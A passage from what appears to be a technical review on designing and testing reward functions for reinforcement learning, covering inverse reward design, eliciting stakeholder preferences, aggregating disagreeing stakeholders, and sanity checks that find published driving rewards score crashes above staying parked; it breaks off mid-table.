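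Designers can also keep shaping separate from the true reward. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once to help the algorithm learn. Knox gives the same advice and suggests plotting both returns as training goes on. The two curves help to locate the fault:

- If both returns stay low, the training is failing.
- If the shaped return rises while the true return stays flat or falls, the shaping is leading the policy astray.
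- If both rise and the behaviour is still bad, the true reward function is the likely culprit.

Few people seem to work this way. Knox examined eight driving papers that used reward shaping, and none described separating the shaping rewards from the true rewards. Only six of the 24 practitioners surveyed had plotted the return while revising their latest reward function.

The same survey suggests that designers often ignore the advice of Knox and colleagues to change the true reward function only after learning something new about the task. Thirteen designers changed their function because learning stalled at a poor level, and seven because the agent found a loophole. Following the advice also makes comparisons between algorithms fairer. If a designer tunes the reward with a component of the algorithm switched on, switching that component off may lower performance merely because the reward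 was tuned for the full algorithm.

### Choosing environments that expose a wrong function

A flawed reward function can pass all these checks if the test environment is too easy. In the Hungry-Thirsty study, at least 11 of the 25 functions that passed in the adjacent-corner layout were wrong, even though value iteration had ruled out training failure.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose a way to calculate what such a pass leaves open. They treat the function that a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environments the designer had in mind. Suppose the return is a weighted sum of features, w·φ(τ), such as the distance travelled and the time spent on grass. A designer whose true weights are w\* writes down the weights w̃, while thinking of an environment M, with a probability that follows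 this rule:

P(w̃ | w\*, M) ∝ exp(β E[w\*·φ(τ)])

The average is over the trajectories that a robot optimising w̃ would produce in M. In other words, designers tend to write functions that lead to good behaviour in the environments they are thinking about. A larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then turns the weights the designer wrote into a probability distribution over the true weights.

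In the paper's main example, a designer has tested a robot on dirt and grass, and it later meets lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in the tests, so the calculation leaves that weight as uncertain as before. The robot draws a sample of plausible reward functions, plans for the worst of them and goes round the lava. Likewise, if a designer had in mind only roads where the car never crashes, writing a crash score of −50 gives almost no evidence that the intended score isn't −100. On an icy day, a planner that allowed for both scores would leave the car parked.

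In simulation, robots using this method entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward function literally. This was true even when they had no lava detector and only 50 raw measurements per square, although the method did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The same caution would also make a robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. Booth and colleagues regard their results as support for the approach, since many reward functions worked in one layout and failed in another. However, the method assumes that designers' errors are random, and their participants tended to make the same mistake.

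Some environments narrow down the possible reward functions much more than others. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, measured this in grid worlds by estimating how many reward functions would lead to the desired route. They then had 80 people design functions for sets of five grids. When few functions gave the right route, people took longer to find one, but the functions they designed had lower regret in new grids, meaning that less value was lost by optimising the designed function instead of the true one. Ratner and colleagues explain that someone who succeeds in such a grid has probably come close to the true function, since few others would have worked. Likewise, passing a test is weak evidence that a reward function is right if almost any function would have passed.

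They also found that people did better by writing a separate function for each environment and letting a program combine them with the same kind of inference as inverse reward design. Across a grid-world study with 30 people and a robot-arm study with 60, this took 51% less time on average than writing one function for all the environments and led to 70% lower regret. However, the researchers showed participants the route or arm movement to reproduce, so participants didn't have to work out what they wanted, which is often the hardest part.

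He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, automate the search for revealing environments. Their method works in rounds:

1. The designer writes a function that works in the current environments.
2. A program uses inverse reward design to calculate which true functions remain plausible.
3. It draws a set of candidate environments and estimates how much the designer's next answer in each would reduce the remaining uncertainty.
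4. It shows the designer the most informative one, and the designer revises the function.

An environment is informative when the still-plausible reward functions would lead to different behaviour in it. Such environments are often edge cases for the current function, although the program doesn't search for failures directly.

He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. They compared it with picking environments at random and with picking the most crowded ones. With simulated designers, whose true reward function the researchers knew, the new method reduced regret faster than either. Crowding was a poor guide to which environments would expose flaws in the reward function. One environment the method found was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current function led to a crash.

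They then asked 14 robotics experts, all from their own institution, to design functions over four rounds with each method. Nobody knew the experts' true functions, so the researchers counted violations of seven rules, including rules against colliding, leaving the road and stopping. In environments the experts hadn't seen, functions designed with the new method led to the fewest violations on average.

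The experts also rated the car's behaviour in each proposed environment. Some of the cases they rated as the clearest failures broke none of the seven rules, and in several of these the car narrowly missed another vehicle. A designer who searched only for rule violations would not have found them, which is a good reason to have people watch the car as well as counting violations.

The study avoids the problem of failed training because a planner calculated each drive directly from a known model of the car. He and Dragan could therefore attribute bad driving to the reward function. This method takes a lot of computation, since in every round the program has to plan a drive in each candidate environment under each plausible reward function. With reinforcement learning, each of those calculations would become a training run, and He and Dragan leave open how to make that practical.

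## Collecting stakeholder judgments to test against

An evaluator can test a reward function without training anything on it, and the obvious standard for comparison is stakeholders' judgments of particular trajectories. Collecting those judgments takes care, because people misread questions, contradict themselves and disagree with one another. The easiest questions also can't reveal some of the worst flaws in the reward function.

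### What to ask

| Question | Driving example | What the answer reveals | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two trajectories | Is a late arrival better than a punctual one with hard braking? | Which is better, but not by how much | Low for each pair, but the pairs add up |
| Choice involving a lottery | Would you leave the car parked or accept a 10% chance of a crash? | A limit on how much better or worse an outcome is | The person has to think about probabilities |
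| Indifference point | What chance of a crash would make the trip no better than staying parked? | The exact position of one outcome between two others | Usually several questions for one number |
| Full ranking | Put these ten trips in order | The order of every pair | Grows quickly with the length of the list |

Choices between guaranteed outcomes show only how a person ranks them. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a safe action is worth 0 and a risky one has an even chance of gaining r or losing 10. Taking the risk is better if r is 11 and worse if r is 9. In both cases, a person prefers the gain to safety and safety to the loss, so comparing those three outcomes would never show whether to take the risk.

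A single question about a lottery can bound the score a stakeholder gives an outcome. In the driving example, arriving scores 10 and staying parked scores 0. Someone who would rather leave the car parked than accept a 10% chance of a crash scores the crash below −90, because at −90 the two options would be equal (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−90) = 0).

An indifference point narrows the limit to one value. Anyone who follows the axioms of expected utility is indifferent between any given option and some gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The chance of the best outcome in that gamble is the option's expected utility, as Abbas explains in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* (2010). People seldom know that probability offhand, so the interviewer starts with gambles that are clearly better or worse than the option and gradually narrows the range.

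A ranking of ten trajectories gives a preference for each of the 45 possible pairs. Sorting them can take as few as 22 or so well-chosen pairwise questions, but this assumes that the person's preferences aren't circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Asking about all 45 pairs takes about twice as long but shows whether the preferences are circular.

### Consistency checks from decision analysis

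Decision analysts asked managers, pilots and hospital staff such questions half a century ago, using a method called multi-attribute utility theory. Von Winterfeldt and Fischer's *Multi-Attribute Utility Theory* (1973) describes it as a combination of measurement models and scaling procedures for evaluating options that differ in several ways people value.

Keeney (1975), in *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, gives a detailed account of one assessment. The subject was Keshavan Nair, a vice-president in the Woodward-Clyde group of engineering consultancies, and one of the ten attributes was retained earnings, from 0% to 8% of fees. Keeney set the utility of 0% at 0 and of 8% at 1. Nair's answers then fixed the points in between:

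- 2% for certain was as good as an even chance of 0% or 8%, so 2% has a utility of 0.5.
- 4% for certain was as good as an even chance of 2% or 8%, so 4% has a utility of 0.75.

As a check, Nair also compared 4% for certain with a gamble between 8% and 0%, and was indifferent when the chance of 8% was 0.75, the number implied by the earlier answers. If Nair had said 0.6, at least one of the answers would have been wrong. Evaluators of reward functions can easily copy this check by asking a question whose answer the earlier replies imply.

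Consistent answers may still depend on details that the question leaves out. Nair also compared having only retained earnings at their best with a gamble that would put all ten attributes at either their best or their worst. Nair found the two equally good when the gamble's chance of the best outcome was 0.75 for a single year, but 0.67 for averages over three years. Retained earnings counted for more in the single-year case because the firm could use them to repair everything else the next year. Similarly, a passenger might accept hard braking on one trip but not on a daily commute.

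People can choose a summary figure without seeing what it involves. An earlier planning committee had set the ideal level of training at 2.25 degrees per professional, counting a bachelor's degree as one and a doctorate as three. A table of possible staff mixes then showed that if a quarter of the staff had only a bachelor's degree, at least half would need doctorates, and Nair lowered the ideal to 2.1. Keeney also criticises the earlier committee for weighting objectives without considering their ranges. People can't meaningfully say whether comfort matters more than time unless they know whether a minute or an hour is at stake.

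The same interviews can show whether a weighted sum, the usual form for a reward function, suits the person at all. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, defines two conditions:

- Preferential independence: how a person trades off two attributes doesn't depend on the levels of the others.
- Utility independence: how a person chooses between gambles on one attribute doesn't depend on the levels of the others.

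Suppose there are at least three attributes, one of them is utility independent of the rest, and every pair that includes it is preferentially independent of the rest. The utility function must then be either a weighted sum or this product:

1 + k u(x) = (1 + k k₁u₁(x₁)) × (1 + k k₂u₂(x₂)) × …

Each uᵢ runs from 0 to 1, and kᵢ is the utility of having attribute i at its best and everything else at its worst. The kᵢ determine the constant k. If the kᵢ add up to 1, a weighted sum is right. Nair's kᵢ added up to about 4.5, which means each improvement was worth much less when other attributes were already good, and a weighted sum can't represent that.

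The planning committee also found a case that violated preferential independence. Because the members cared about fairness between junior and senior staff, how much of the firm's earnings they would give up to raise junior staff's pay depended on how large a raise the senior staff had received.

Even answers that pass every check may not predict a person's other choices. Keeney describes how Yntema and Klem built utility functions for 20 US Air Force pilots, covering the safety of landings with different cloud ceilings, visibility and remaining fuel. Each pilot then chose the better of two landings in 40 pairs, and they compared these choices with the ones his utility function predicted. They judged the results satisfactory, though Keeney's survey gives no rate of agreement. The method doesn't require specialist training. Keeney found that a hospital nurse who ordered blood and had no scientific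 training got through the questions very smoothly.

### Judging a clip by what comes next

Whole trajectories can be long, so researchers often show people short clips instead, but this makes people's judgments ambiguous. Suppose one clip ends with a car speeding towards a brick wall, and another shows a car scraping the wall as it escapes. Only the second clip contains any damage, but Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer it because they can see that the car in the first is about to crash.

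Most methods that learn rewards from such choices assume that people consider only the rewards within each clip, its partial return:

P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(G₁ − G₂))

Knox and colleagues propose replacing the partial return G with the clip's regret, with the sign reversed. When actions have certain outcomes, the regret is:

regret = V\*(start) − (G + V\*(end))

V\*(s) is the highest return obtainable from state s. A clip has zero regret if every action in it was the best available, and its regret grows as the car gets into a worse position than necessary.

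To compare the two models, the researchers recruited people online to judge clips of a delivery van moving on a 10-by-10 grid. The van gained 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. It lost 1 or 2 points per step, depending on the road surface, and received small bonuses for coins and penalties for roadblocks. The instructions presented the points as dollars, and participants drove the van before judging 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

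They measured how well each model predicted answers it hadn't seen, using a loss for which lower is better. Regret scored 0.57, partial return 0.62 and guessing 0.69. These losses correspond to giving the actual answers a typical probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%. Regret was the better model, but both left most of the variation unexplained. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed, which also supports regret. However, participants had learned the reward function from the instructions, so the study shows how people express goals that someone else has given them.

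Asking stakeholders to compare complete trips instead of clips avoids much of the ambiguity. The two models make identical predictions when both trajectories begin in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Complete trips can also differ in length, which matters because partial returns from equally long clips can't show whether each extra step should subtract a point or add one.

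When chance affects the outcome, a poor decision can have a good result, as when someone buys a lottery ticket that happens to win. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or its result, and that training or the interface influences which they choose, so the interviewer should tell them which to judge.

People may also be wrong about what will happen after a clip ends. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) describe a robot that has to reach treasure on a grid. In clip A, the robot moves one step left, and in clip B, it moves two steps right, towards the treasure. Someone who wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge reappears on the right will choose A. An analyst who assumes that this person understands the grid will conclude that they value being on the left.

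Marklund and Van Roy suggest scoring each clip by its partial return plus V(end), the return the person expects after the clip ends, whether or not they are right. Fitting both the reward function and V to the person's choices can separate their goals from their beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this recovers the person's preferences under certain conditions, and it worked in simulations where the choosers had mistaken beliefs. One condition is that the person sees a clip's effect on the future as temporary, which is hard to accept when the clip shows a fatal crash.

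Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, argue that false beliefs can make a correct reward function impossible. In their example, one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, and the supervisor mixes them up. Any reward that looks right to the supervisor will therefore lead the robot to the unsafe state. But this depends on attaching the reward to the switches, which their example requires because the robot can't act once it reaches an end state. A reward for arriving in the safe state would look right to the supervisor and also lead the robot there. This is a good reason to ask stakeholders about outcomes and let the planner work out how to reach them.

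### Checking whether any reward function could fit

If no reward function could match a person's answers, a mismatch is weak evidence against the function being tested. The simplest check is to look for circles, where the person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Ten trajectories contain 120 sets of three, and someone who answered all 45 pairs at random would produce a circle in about 30 of them. One or two circles may be slips or near-ties, and the evaluator can repeat those questions.

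The axioms of expected utility suggest further questions to ask stakeholders. Bowling and colleagues illustrate independence with two identically weighted coins. One pays an apple on heads, the other pays a banana on heads, and both pay chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin, however the coins are weighted. Asking people to choose between the fruits and then between the coins tests the axiom. If a person rejects every gamble that includes a fatal crash, however unlikely, continuity fails and no finite penalty for the crash will match that person's preferences.

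Completeness fails if a person can't compare two outcomes. Knox and colleagues offered both "same" and "can't tell" as answers and excluded the "can't tell" answers. That is reasonable when fitting a model, but an evaluator should count them, because the stakeholder has given no ordering for the function to match.

Someone who passes all these tests may still want something that no Markov (per-step) reward can express, as the passenger who minds only the third hard braking does. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, whether the task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of trajectories.

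One of their examples has two states and two actions, and it is easy to recast as driving. A road has two stretches and two lanes, left (L) and right (R). The passengers don't mind which lane the car uses, but they dislike changing lanes. They therefore rank the trips LL and RR above LR and RL. Suppose the state records only which stretch the car is on, so that the reward for each stretch depends only on the lane the car uses there:

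- G(LL) + G(RR) = r₁(L) + r₂(L) + r₁(R) + r₂(R)
- G(LR) + G(RL) = r₁(L) + r₂(R) + r₁(R) + r₂(L)

The two totals are always equal, so LL and RR can't both score higher than LR and RL. The passengers are consistent, but the state leaves out something they care about. If the state also records the previous lane, a penalty for changing lanes solves the problem.

A computer can check larger cases. Each judgment that one trajectory is better than another becomes an inequality with the rewards as unknowns. Linear programming, a standard method for solving such inequalities, can search for rewards that satisfy them all by the widest margin. If the best margin is zero, no reward function fits. Abel and colleagues prove that the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem if the environment is finite and the rewards can take any value.

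They also show that a task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single function that suits them all. An evaluator should therefore enter judgments from different roads into the same program. Since one mistaken judgment can make the program fail, the evaluator should recheck conflicting judgments before concluding that the state is at fault. A successful fit is weak evidence if the function has many free weights and there are few judgments.

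### When stakeholders disagree

A group's judgments can be inconsistent even when each member's judgments are consistent. Suppose a driverless taxi has to get past a housing estate. The passenger wants to arrive quickly, a resident wants to limit fast traffic near the houses, and the operator wants to save fuel. The table gives invented utilities, scaled from 0 for each person's worst trip to 1 for their best, and the averages under three sets of weights.

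| Trip | Passenger | Resident | Operator | Equal weights | Passenger counts double | Operator counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, at normal speed | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Detour around the estate | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Direct, at a crawl | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Breakdown that blocks the road | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The passenger and the operator prefer the direct trip to the detour. The passenger and the resident prefer the detour to the crawl. The resident and the operator prefer the crawl to the direct trip. These majority preferences form a cycle, although no individual's preferences do, so any reward function will disagree with at least one majority.

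The evaluator could test only against judgments that everyone shares. Here, all three people put the breakdown last, which settles three of the six pairs. Nobody has to decide whose interests count, and a function that fails the test contradicts a judgment everyone holds. But the test leaves out the pairs in dispute, so a function that simply copies the passenger's ranking would pass.

Weighting the parties gives a complete ordering and a single verdict. Keeney (1976), in *Preference Models of Environmental Impact*, suggests building a utility function for each group and having the decision maker build another that combines them, which makes the trade-offs between groups explicit. The drawback is that each set of weights in the table produces a different winner. Setting everyone's best trip at 1 also assumes that the passenger and the resident have the same amount at stake.

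Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a function meant to represent everyone may reflect average preferences and neglect minorities. They describe welfare functions that can favour people who do badly. The generalised Gini function sorts the utilities and gives the lowest ones the most weight, while Nash welfare takes the geometric mean. In the example, Nash welfare ranks the detour highest, at 0.79, against 0.74 for the crawl and 0.71 for the direct trip. Doubling all of one person's utilities wouldn't change this ranking, but changing which outcome counts as zero could.

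Reporting a separate score for each party avoids having to choose weights. A function that copies the passenger's ranking agrees with the passenger on all six pairs but with the resident and the operator on only four each, which shows its bias toward the passenger. Keeney points out that comparing groups in this way can also suggest new options that everyone likes. But somebody still has to decide whether the function is good enough, and that is hard to do from a long list of scores.

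The accuracy of the scores also depends on who provides the judgments. Keeney describes a study of where to build nuclear power stations on the New England coast, with separate utility functions for environmentalists, power companies, regulators and local groups. The answers came from individuals who knew each group's interests, which is easier than asking the groups but adds another source of error.

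Finally, designers can train policies for many weights and let the stakeholders choose. People then react to actual behaviour, and if their preferences change they can switch policies without retraining. Vamplew and colleagues note that consulting or voting takes time, and that most available algorithms are efficient only for a few objectives, typically two to four. A vote also brings back the original problem, since the majority preferences of the three people in the example would form a cycle. Stakeholders judging trained policies also see only what those policies happen to do.

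The best default seems to be to score a reward function separately against each stakeholder's judgments, and to require any function to at least satisfy the judgments they share. Choosing a single function requires weighting the stakeholders, but those weights should be part of that choice and not hidden inside the test. At Woodward-Clyde, interviews with each member of the planning committee led to only minor changes in Nair's utility function before it could serve as a consensus. Consensus would probably be harder to reach between a taxi operator and the people who live along its routes, because they have much less in common than colleagues at one firm.

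### Asking about trajectories that never happened

All these questions need trajectories to ask about, and obtaining bad ones can be expensive or dangerous. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoid running any policy in their 2026 method, EARS (Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification). It describes each trajectory only by its feature totals, such as how many people became critically ill and how strict the lockdown was. The method has two stages:

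1. Two language models, one in the role of a stakeholder and the other in the role of a facilitator, discuss the task. They produce a short list of measurable features, with a likely range for each total.
2. A program draws random totals within those ranges to create imagined trajectories. It picks the pair whose order is most uncertain given the answers so far, asks which is better, and updates the weight on each feature.

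The two trajectories in a pair differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare. When the program assumes the answers contain no errors, it looks for the pair on which the remaining possible weights disagree most.

The researchers tested EARS on pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses for diabetes and self-driving cars on a motorway, with two reference rewards for each. They measured success on 500 trajectories from a simulator, using the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. In one experiment, Gemini 3 answered the questions using a description of the goals. The table compares the results with asking the model to write a reward function directly from the same description. The "realistic" description was what a careful person might write, and the "detailed" one came from a model given the reference reward's code.

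| Reference reward | Direct request, realistic | EARS, realistic | Direct request, detailed | EARS, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: strict, steady rules | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Diabetes: low health risk | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Diabetes: low cost and risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic: high mean speed | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

EARS did much worse on the other two reference rewards, which trade infections against restrictions and speed against safe distances. Even with the detailed description, it scored only 0.32 and 0.20. These are averages of three runs, and some varied widely, but the weak results came on explicit trade-offs, where designers most need help.

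In another experiment, the researchers generated the answers from the reference reward, and EARS matched or beat methods that learned from real trajectories. The reference rewards score real steps, so the researchers first had to translate them into scores for feature totals. They fitted that translation to the same 500 trajectories they later used for the evaluation, which may have inflated EARS's results. The experiment also used 1,000 error-free answers or 2,000 noisy ones. At the rate of the delivery-van study, collecting 1,000 answers would take 20 to 25 people.

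No people answered the questions, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave a human study to future work. They don't know whether people can reason sensibly about combinations that may be physically impossible, such as a pandemic with no restrictions and hardly any infections. Woodward-Clyde's ideal of 2.25 degrees per professional is a reason for doubt, because it also looked reasonable until someone worked out what achieving it would require.

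EARS also assumes that the value of a trajectory is a weighted sum of its totals, and it includes no questions about gambles. Keeney gives an example in which one option kills half the fish in a stream, and another has an even chance of killing all of them or none. Both kill half on average, so a weighted sum of fish deaths gives them equal value, but Keeney expects most people to prefer the certain loss. An evaluator who borrows the EARS method should add some questions about gambles.

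## Testing a reward function on paper before training

An evaluator can test a reward function by imagining a few trajectories whose ranking people agree on, calculating their returns, and checking whether the returns give the same ranking. Most of what follows comes from eight sanity checks for reward functions that Knox and colleagues wrote and applied to published driving research.

### A pair that everyone ranks the same way

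The evaluator starts with two trajectories, A and B, whose order nobody would dispute, and checks that the function agrees:

A is worse than B ⟺ G(A) < G(B)

A single mismatch proves that the function has a flaw, but not how serious the flaw is. Getting a pair wrong is a serious error if people strongly prefer one of the two trajectories. Knox and colleagues therefore compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. In the running example, the crashing car's return is −50 and the parked car's is 0, so the function passes.

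It's easy to write a reward function that ranks a bad outcome above a better one. In a lecture example, Knox gives a car 1 point for each of four steps of progress and takes away 1 point when it crashes on the fifth. The drive that ends in a crash earns 3 points in total, while staying parked earns 0. A designer who compares the penalty with the reward for one step will think they balance, but for crashing to score worse than staying parked, the penalty has to be larger than everything the car earned before the crash.

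The evaluator only needs the total of each attribute for a trip, such as the distance driven, the time taken and the number of collisions, and doesn't have to work out every state and action. Finding these totals requires assumptions about the trip's speed and length.

### How much risk the function accepts

A function that passes the first test may still tolerate far too many crashes. To find out, the evaluator adds a successful trip and looks for the indifference point, the probability p of success at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked:

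G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

With returns of 10, 0 and −50, this becomes 0 = 10p − 50(1 − p), so p = 5/6. The function gives the same expected return to leaving the car parked as to a policy that completes five trips for every crash.

Knox and colleagues convert this probability into a distance, which is easier to judge. The car drives p/(1 − p) full trips per crash, plus half a trip before the crash itself:

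km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

In the example, the car covers 5.5 trip lengths per crash, or 55 km if a trip is 10 km long. Any policy that crashes less often than that beats staying at home. The method also works outside driving, but it needs a safe default and a gamble that can succeed or fail. In a video game, for example, a player can finish a level at once or stay to collect more points and risk running out of time.

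The same equation gives the crash return that a chosen safety level requires. If the level is K km per collision and a trip is L km long, then:

G(crash) = G(parked) − (K/L − 0.5) × (G(success) − G(parked))

| Safety level | Successful trips per crash | Crash return needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55 km per collision | 5 | −50 |
| 2,000 km per collision | 199.5 | −1,995 |
| 75,000 km per collision | 7,499.5 | −74,995 |

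The lower two levels are roughly the figures that Knox and colleagues imply for drunk and sober American drivers aged 16 and 17. They started from police-reported collisions and assumed that a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08 multiplies the risk by 37. Society lets teenagers of that age drive sober but not drunk, so the two figures give very rough bounds on the risk it accepts, though stakeholders may well accept less risk from a machine.

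If the function gives reward per kilometre instead of per trip, and a parked car earns nothing, the calculation is simpler because trip length doesn't matter. With 1 point per kilometre and a crash penalty of 2,000 points, driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when the car averages one collision every 2,000 km.

### What the tests found in published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published from 2017 to 2020. They studied ten closely, usually writing to the researchers for missing details. In one of the ten, a collision appeared impossible, which left nine reward functions to test. Seven of them scored the crash higher than the parked car.

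The table lists the returns by driving task. Its last column, calculated from the same assumptions, shows how long the car has to drive to earn back the penalty for a crash.

| Task | Parked | Crash halfway | Success | Driving that pays for a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd of pedestrians | −120 | −2,342 | −31 | None does |
| Junction | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 | None does |
| Roundabout | −50 | 602 | 1,225 | 0.2 seconds |
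| Motorway | 0 | 674 | 1,358 | 0.3 seconds |
| Town A | 0 | 501 | 1,003 | 0.1 seconds |
| Town B | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 | 1.8 seconds |
| Town C | −3,711 | 175 | 550 | 6.7 seconds |
| Town D | 25 | 599 | 1,200 | 0.1 seconds |
| Racing game | 0 | 532,980 | 1,065,960 | No penalty |

In Town A, the function gives 1 point per metre of progress. Wrecking the car subtracts 0.00002 points, and being entirely in the wrong lane at the time subtracts 2, so the whole accident cancels out about two metres of progress. The racing function doesn't penalise crashes at all, though Knox and colleagues say that nobody should hold a racing game to real-world safety standards.

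The two functions that passed, for the crowd and the junction, did badly on the indifference test. They accept a collision every 1.02 km and every 0.11 km. None of the nine therefore demands safer driving than the estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, and even the most cautious would approve a policy that crashes about 2,000 times as often. (For the crowd function, Knox and colleagues print a crash return of −515.71, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. Their indifference point of 0.9617 fits the −2,342 in the table.)

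These results depend on assumptions about speed, distance and what happens to a parked car. Knox and colleagues invite readers to try others, but the main findings hold. All seven failing functions give the crash a positive return, so they rank it above even a car that is never driven and scores 0. For the junction, the parked car's score assumes a time limit of 20 seconds. A limit of 60 seconds, which the original researchers used when something blocked the view, lowers the result from 0.11 to 0.05 km per collision, and scoring the parked car at 0 raises it to 0.26 km. All three results are thousands of times lower than the drunk teenager's figure. The gap is so large that it matters little whether collisions in a simulator are milder than those the police record.

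Small crash penalties still appear in more recent work. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a reward of 25 for success, −10 for hitting another vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. A parked car earns nothing for speed or progress. On these final rewards alone, a policy that hits another vehicle on seven trips out of ten and succeeds on the other three scores better than staying parked (0.3 × 25 − 0.7 × 10 = 0.5), and the rewards for speed and progress widen the gap. Safe reinforcement learning usually puts a separate limit on risk, which may prevent such behavior. An evaluator would then have to test that limit as well, because the reward itself does so little to discourage crashes.

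### Whether a harsh penalty stops the car from learning

Penalties this large bring back the objection that an unskilled policy will learn never to move, and the arithmetic supports it. With a crash return of −1,995, a policy that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of −190.5. The expected return is still about −10 at one crash in a hundred trips, and becomes clearly positive, at about 8, only at one in a thousand. With a crash return of −50, even the policy that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 4, so training can still favor driving.

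The same arithmetic supports Knox and colleagues' reply that the true penalty shouldn't depend on the learner's skill. For a policy that crashes on one trip in ten, driving beats parking only if the crash return is above −90. For one that crashes on one trip in a hundred, the limit is −990. A designer who set the penalty to suit the learner's skill would have to keep raising it as the car improved, even though nobody's view of crashes had changed. Besides temporary shaping, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well. They leave it to future research to test whether these remedies work well enough for driving.

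Large penalties can also fail because some algorithms clip rewards to a fixed range. Knox warns about a function that gives −1,000,000 for a collision and 1 for reaching the goal. If the algorithm clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the collision penalty shrinks to −1, the same size as the reward for arriving. Under the original function, a policy must be almost perfectly safe to get a positive average reward, but after clipping it can crash on almost half its trips and still get one. Dividing all the rewards by a million would prevent the clipping without changing how the function ranks policies, but the reward for arriving would then be so small that it might barely affect what the algorithm learns.

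### Attributes that are missing, repeated or beside the point

The two tests treat the function as a whole. Reading its terms can reveal other problems, starting with outcomes it ignores, such as passenger comfort. Knox and colleagues compared the ten functions with their own list of the attributes that matter in driving and found that each function omitted at least one. They considered a missing attribute only a warning sign in an earlier version of their article, but a flaw in the journal version.

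They admit that this judgment is highly subjective. For example, the crowd function penalises time and acceleration, which together may roughly cover fuel use. Penalising acceleration also partly accounts for comfort, but it doesn't capture passengers' fear when a car brakes safely but very late.

Two terms may also measure the same thing. A crash penalty and a repair charge both count damage to the car. Suppose the 50-point crash penalty already includes 15 points for repairs, and the designer adds a separate repair charge of 15. A crash now returns −65, so it takes 6.5 successful trips to offset one instead of 5. The extra caution may be welcome, but the designer didn't intend it. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the crash penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other objects and damage to the car, then dropping the part that the repair charge already covers. Deleting either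 term entirely would leave something out, because the crash penalty also covers injuries and the repair charge also covers ordinary wear. They treat redundancy as a warning sign rather than a definite error, because overlapping terms can still rank outcomes correctly.

Shi and Knox propose a more systematic way to choose the terms. The designer lists every objective and keeps asking why it matters. For example, avoiding traffic and roadworks are both ways of saving time, so one term for time can replace them. The designer then finds measurable variables for the remaining objectives, draws a diagram of which variables cause which, and assigns each variable a cost. A variable is covered if the function includes it or if all its direct causes are covered. An algorithm then finds the lowest-cost set that covers everything important.

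This should remove a lot of duplication, but replacing an outcome with its causes is risky. For example, speed contributes to crashes, but a function that penalises speed instead of crashes would penalise a driver for accelerating out of danger. Shi and Knox report no experiments, so it's unclear how often the algorithm would make such a replacement.

Reward shaping also has the problem of rewarding a means instead of an end. Of the 19 driving papers, 13 clearly included shaping, two arguably did and four did not. Examples of shaping included rewards for overtaking or keeping a distance from other cars, and penalties for changing lanes, not steering straight ahead or having the turn signal on.

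To check a suspicious term, the evaluator can look for a situation in which better driving would score worse. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Staying in lane is a habit of good drivers, but people don't want it for its own sake, so no weight on lane changes would reflect their interests. A penalty for using fuel also discourages some good driving, such as accelerating to avoid a collision. But people do want to save fuel, and using some of it for safety can improve the overall outcome. Knox and colleagues point out that if the weights are right, avoiding a collision counts for far more than the fuel used. If designers keep a shaping term, Knox and colleagues expect them to use a method with a known guarantee or to argue persuasively that the term is safe.

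The remaining checks concern loopholes, trial-and-error design and incomplete descriptions of the problem.

### How far ahead the function counts

All the returns above are plain sums. If the function has a discount factor, few people can tell from a number like 0.99 how much it shrinks later rewards. Knox recommends calculating how far ahead a reward has to be before it keeps only 10%, 1% or 0.1% of its value:

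time = length of one step × ln(share kept) / ln(γ)

For driving software that acts every tenth of a second, this gives:

| γ | 10% left after | 1% left after | 0.1% left after |
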